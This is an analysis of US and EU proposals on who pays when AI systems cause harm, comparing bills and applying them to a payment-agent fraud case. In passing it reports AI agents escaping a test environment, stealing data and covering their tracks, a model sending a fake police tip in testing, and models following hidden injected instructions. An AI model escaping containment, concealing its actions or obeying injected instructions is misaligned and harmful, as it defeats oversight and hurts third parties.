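The administration has also pressured companies directly. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

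A company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply with a demand to remedy harm. But the demand doesn't give a victim a right to compensation or settle whether the developer could make a careless deployer or user contribute.

### Making developers pay first

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Durbin argues in a release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, that technology companies have designed chatbots for profit rather than users' safety, and that lawsuits would force them to take safety seriously.

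The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, gives a victim four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer is liable even if it took all possible care. A victim alleging careless design normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. However, a court may infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which would remove one of the client's main obstacles under current law.

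A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it intentionally misuses the system and thereby causes the harm. The same applies if it makes a substantial modification that changes what the system is or does and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have expected. Otherwise, if a solvent developer is before the court, the court must dismiss the claim against the deployer on request.

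If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable for whatever the developer would have owed. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a start-up that later becomes insolvent, and a defect in the system injures a patient. The hospital could owe the patient full compensation even if it used the system as intended. It could try to recover the money from the start-up, but a claim against an insolvent company is usually worth little.

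This goes further than ordinary joint and several liability, which makes one wrongdoer cover another's missing share. Here a deployer could have to pay the developer's share without having done anything wrong. The rule does protect victims, and it gives deployers a reason to buy from solvent or insured suppliers. Foreign developers would also have to appoint a U.S. agent to receive legal papers, which should leave fewer developers that victims cannot sue.

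The bill is less clear about what happens if both companies are at fault. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Suppose the developer caused $600,000 of a loss and a bankrupt deployer caused $400,000. The developer would owe the whole $1 million under joint and several liability, but only $600,000 if it owes just its "portion", which could leave the victim $400,000 short. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, mentions joint and several liability but omits the words about portions. A court would have to choose between the two readings.

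Another objection is that the bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, which Mondaq notes raises concerns about fairness and due process. Liability for past conduct can compensate victims, but it cannot make a developer more careful with a model it released two years ago. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* also points out that the bill doesn't define "manifestly unreasonable", even though a victim need not prove that a better design existed if the actual design fits that description.

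Two newer drafts focus on harm to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc, it would also hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Treating third parties differently from customers makes sense because a customer can compare products, negotiate terms or decide not to use an agent, while a third party may not know that the agent exists until it causes harm.

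The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R), would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover the intrusions of summer 2026, which existing hacking law fits poorly because nobody at the companies intended them. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI progress.

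The main objection to making developers strictly liable is that other parties may become careless, like the deployer in the earlier example that had no reason to add a payee check. Developers could reduce this problem by refusing to supply deployers that lack basic safeguards, but to do so they would have to inspect the products of thousands of customers.

### The ARCH Act and the chain of development

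The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has written a stricter bill for catastrophes. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a template for states to adopt. It would class developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. The developer would be liable without proof of carelessness or a defect.

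The Institute's reasons are that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, a few companies profit from creating it, and no deployer could absorb or insure the resulting losses. In a summary of a separate product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that only developers control a model's design, training data and testing, and that they use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms.

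Every frontier developer in the "chain of development" would be liable. The chain includes the company that trained the original model, any company that substantially trained it further, and any company that released the weights that made the harmful use possible. To count as a frontier developer, a company must have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The number is in brackets so that a legislature can change it. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model would therefore not be in the chain.

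Suppose one large developer releases an open-weight model, another trains it further to operate power stations, and the resulting system causes a blackout that costs $3 billion. Under the bill, the victims could collect the full sum from either developer, and the one that paid could then seek contribution from the other. The court would consider how far each company's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how far each contributed to the model's setup, and how close each company's actions were to the harm in time and function. The bill doesn't weight these factors, so two courts could divide the same $3 billion quite differently.

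The ARCH Act would make an open-weight developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those involving models that other people derived from its own. Unlike the shared emissions scheme, the Act would not exempt developers that give their models away. But it would also hold them liable for copies they can no longer fix, and could discourage open releases.

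The chain also includes the developer of a model that another company "distilled", meaning that the company trained a new model on the first model's outputs. The developer might then owe damages for a rival's product, perhaps even if the rival had used the outputs without permission. The developer's best defence would be that its contribution was too remote to count as a cause.

The ARCH Act exempts deployers, cloud companies, end users and firms that build the model into products, provided they are not under common management with a developer in the chain. The exemption covers only claims under the Act. A victim could still sue a careless deployer for negligence, so the bill doesn't place all the responsibility on developers.

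The ARCH Act applies only if a model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. The deaths and injuries can also add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Vermont's and New York's climate superfund laws also cover only the largest fossil fuel companies, but they set the threshold by how much a company's fuel emitted. Because the ARCH Act sets its threshold by the size of the harm, it can treat similar disasters very differently. The families of 100 people killed need not prove fault, but they may have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability if one fewer person dies.

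A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth, and the ARCH Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Weil's proposal addresses this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same dangers. The ARCH Act excludes smaller cases, so a developer might pay nothing under it until a disaster bankrupts the company.

### Making several parties answer for their own conduct

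Hawley also supports the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make both developers and operators liable when AI agents hack into computers. He wrote it with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, in response to that summer's intrusions. In the best-known one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and tried to steal data and cover their tracks, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Ohm told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read like an indictment containing a confession.

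Hawley's bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and apply different tests to operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or losses. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face civil claims and criminal charges, and both the federal government and state attorneys general could prosecute.

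Hawley argues that an AI agent is a product, and that its makers should be responsible if they make it recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. Murphy adds that company executives should face punishment, possibly including prison. Under the bill's tests, a developer could not escape liability by blaming a reckless operator, because each party is responsible for its own lapse. This resembles the view that one person's blame is not reduced because others are also to blame. A civil court would still have to decide how much each party owes.

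The test for developer liability should become easier to meet with every incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company whose agents broke into outside systems could plausibly claim it had not known they might. The words "should have known" also give developers less reason to avoid testing, because a developer that never checked whether its agent could hack would be in little better position than one that checked and ignored the result.

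Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, does not expect that a charge under the existing hacking law would succeed in these cases. He also doubts that amending the law would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed instead that the United States must not fall behind China. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill by 1 October.

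The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would impose a broader duty on both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft is meant to create a single federal rulebook. Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), doubts that it would, because it lets states adopt stronger protections and may leave much of their general consumer law in place. This could help victims, but companies that operate nationwide would still face different rules in different states.

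### Leaving the loss with professionals and users

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers whose products are used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. If the product made an error while a professional was serving a client, the client could not sue the developer. In return, the developer would have to publish the specification that guides the model's behaviour and a description of its tests and limitations, and explain its known failures to the professionals who use it. The developer would lose immunity if it acted recklessly or failed to update these documents within 30 days of finding a new kind of failure.

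Lummis reasons that professionals already owe their clients a duty of care, and that they can choose and supervise AI tools properly if they know the tools' weaknesses. Lummis's bill would reward developers for passing on a record of those weaknesses, much as companies pass on a record of emissions in an E-liability ledger. This approach has some support from De Chiara and colleagues, who found that user liability works well if buyers can tell how reliable a system is.

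The bill requires developers to disclose a model's failures but not to reduce them. Suppose one model obeys hidden instructions in 6% of attacks and another in 2%. If both developers publish their figures and meet the other conditions, both are immune. The bill would improve safety only if professionals understood the difference and could afford the better model. It also does little for a client whose accountant cannot pay damages, since the client cannot recover them from an immune developer.

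The White House took a similar position in its legislative framework of March 2026. According to The Fulcrum, the framework would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and it advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. Bessent has said that creators should be liable for what they build. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for what a model does on its own and other people are liable for what they make it do.

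That distinction does not work in the payment-agent case. The fraudster misused the model, but only by exploiting a flaw that its developer knew about. If his act counts as third-party misuse, the developer never has to pay for the flaw, because the flaw does harm only when somebody exploits it.

The opposite approach would protect end users from negligence claims and leave developers and deployers to pay. Supporters argue that users can otherwise become "liability sinks", held liable for harm caused by AI systems they have little control over. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a related idea in criminal law. The person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for most offences arising from how a car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to.

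A broad liability shield for users would remove one reason for them to be careful. An accounting firm can recognise a suspicious payment more easily than a passenger can correct a self-driving car. The shield could also leave victims worse off. If the economic loss rule protected the developer and the deployer, as it might in California, shielding the accounting firm would leave its client with nobody to sue for negligence. A legislature could avoid this by protecting users only when the victim has a claim against a supplier that can pay.

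### Europe's withdrawn directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier without deciding which party in the supply chain should pay. The directive would have applied to claims that required proof of fault under national law.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. The victim would first have had to prove the carelessness, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and show that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

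A French client in the payment-agent case could have used that presumption, because French negligence law covers financial losses. The client would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, and French law would have determined how the defendants shared the damages. The right to evidence would not have applied, because the payment agent is not a high-risk system.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Members of the European Parliament had been divided. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the proposal in Parliament, wanted to keep it, while Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, called it premature and unnecessary.

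Calls for AI liability legislation returned in October 2026, after the incidents with AI agents. In an interview with Jahangir, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and the case for a renewed European approach. Nobody can yet tell how well the existing rules work, because the new Product Liability Directive is only now taking effect and the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. This is the argument for waiting, but experience will not close the gaps that are already certain, such as the Product Liability Directive's exclusion of claims by companies and for purely financial losses.

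### How the proposals compare

The proposals differ most in what happens after the victim wins the case. A dash in the comparison means that the accounts by Stanciuc, 葉, and Hashim and colleagues do not cover that point.

| Proposal | Whom the victim can sue | Standard of liability | How defendants share | Indemnities and other contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer if it modifies or misuses the system, or stands in for the developer | Negligence, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Joint and several, with unclear wording about each party's portion | Waivers and unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable; a stand-in deployer can recover from the developer |
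| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Liability despite reasonable care | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | Liability for a model's unintended actions | — | — |
| ARCH Act | Any frontier developer in the chain | Strict, for catastrophic harm only | Joint and several, then contribution by causal role | Indemnities from anyone but a frontier developer void |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Missing safeguards for the developer; knowledge for the operator | — | — |
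| RISE Act | The professional; the developer only if it loses its immunity | Ordinary state law | Ordinary state law | Ordinary contract law |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Any party at fault | Fault, with help in proving causation | National law | National law |

How a developer-first law treats indemnities can determine whether the developer ultimately pays. The AI LEAD Act would stop a developer from using its contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit its liability. But the bill does not mention clauses that make a deployer reimburse the developer, and a developer could argue that these remain valid because the victim can still collect the full sum. If it won that argument, it would pay the victim and then recover the money from the deployer. The ARCH Act prevents this by voiding deployers' and users' promises to indemnify a frontier developer.

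### The payment-agent case under three bills

The AI LEAD Act gives the right to sue only to individuals and attorneys general, although its headings refer to harm to businesses. A client could therefore sue under the Act only if the client is a person, not a company.

Under the bill, a "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system, so the deployer that built the bookkeeping agent would be the agent's developer. The accounting firm would become a "deployer" because it operates the agent for its business. The client could therefore sue both the company that trained the model and the company that built the agent. It could point to a payee check as a reasonable alternative design for the agent, and to a rival model that better resists hidden instructions as one for the model.

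The accounting firm would owe nothing under the bill for failing to read the request, because that is not intentional misuse. The client could probably still sue the firm for negligence under state law. The bill has no rule for dividing damages between two developers. If the court scaled the earlier jury's shares of 50% for the model's developer and 30% for the deployer to total 100%, the model's developer would owe $625,000 and the deployer $375,000.

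If the deployer were bankrupt, however, the accounting firm might have to take its place. The firm could then owe $375,000 because the agent lacked a payee check, more than the $200,000 the jury originally assigned it for its own carelessness. A bill meant to make developers pay first could therefore shift part of the loss back to the user.

In version B, the bill also leaves a causation problem unsolved. The client has to prove that each defendant's lapse was a proximate cause of the loss, and courts usually start with the but-for test. A court that applied this test strictly would excuse the deployer and leave the model's developer to bear the whole $1 million.

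The RISE Act would shift the loss away from the developer. If the accounting firm's staff count as professionals, the payment counts as an error, and the developer has published its test results, the client could not sue the developer. Under joint and several liability, the client could still collect $1 million from the deployer or the accounting firm, if both are liable. Under several liability, it might collect only $500,000, because some states let a jury assign part of the fault to the developer even though it is immune. In California, the RISE Act might change very little, since the economic loss rule probably protects the developer already.

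The ARCH Act would not apply. A theft of $1 million is far below its $1 billion threshold, and stolen money may not count as property damage. Adding up similar thefts would not reach the threshold either. If the developer and the deployer took no precautions and 1,000 accounting firms used the agent, their clients would lose about $80 million a year. The client would have to rely on the state's other laws, which the ARCH Act leaves in place.
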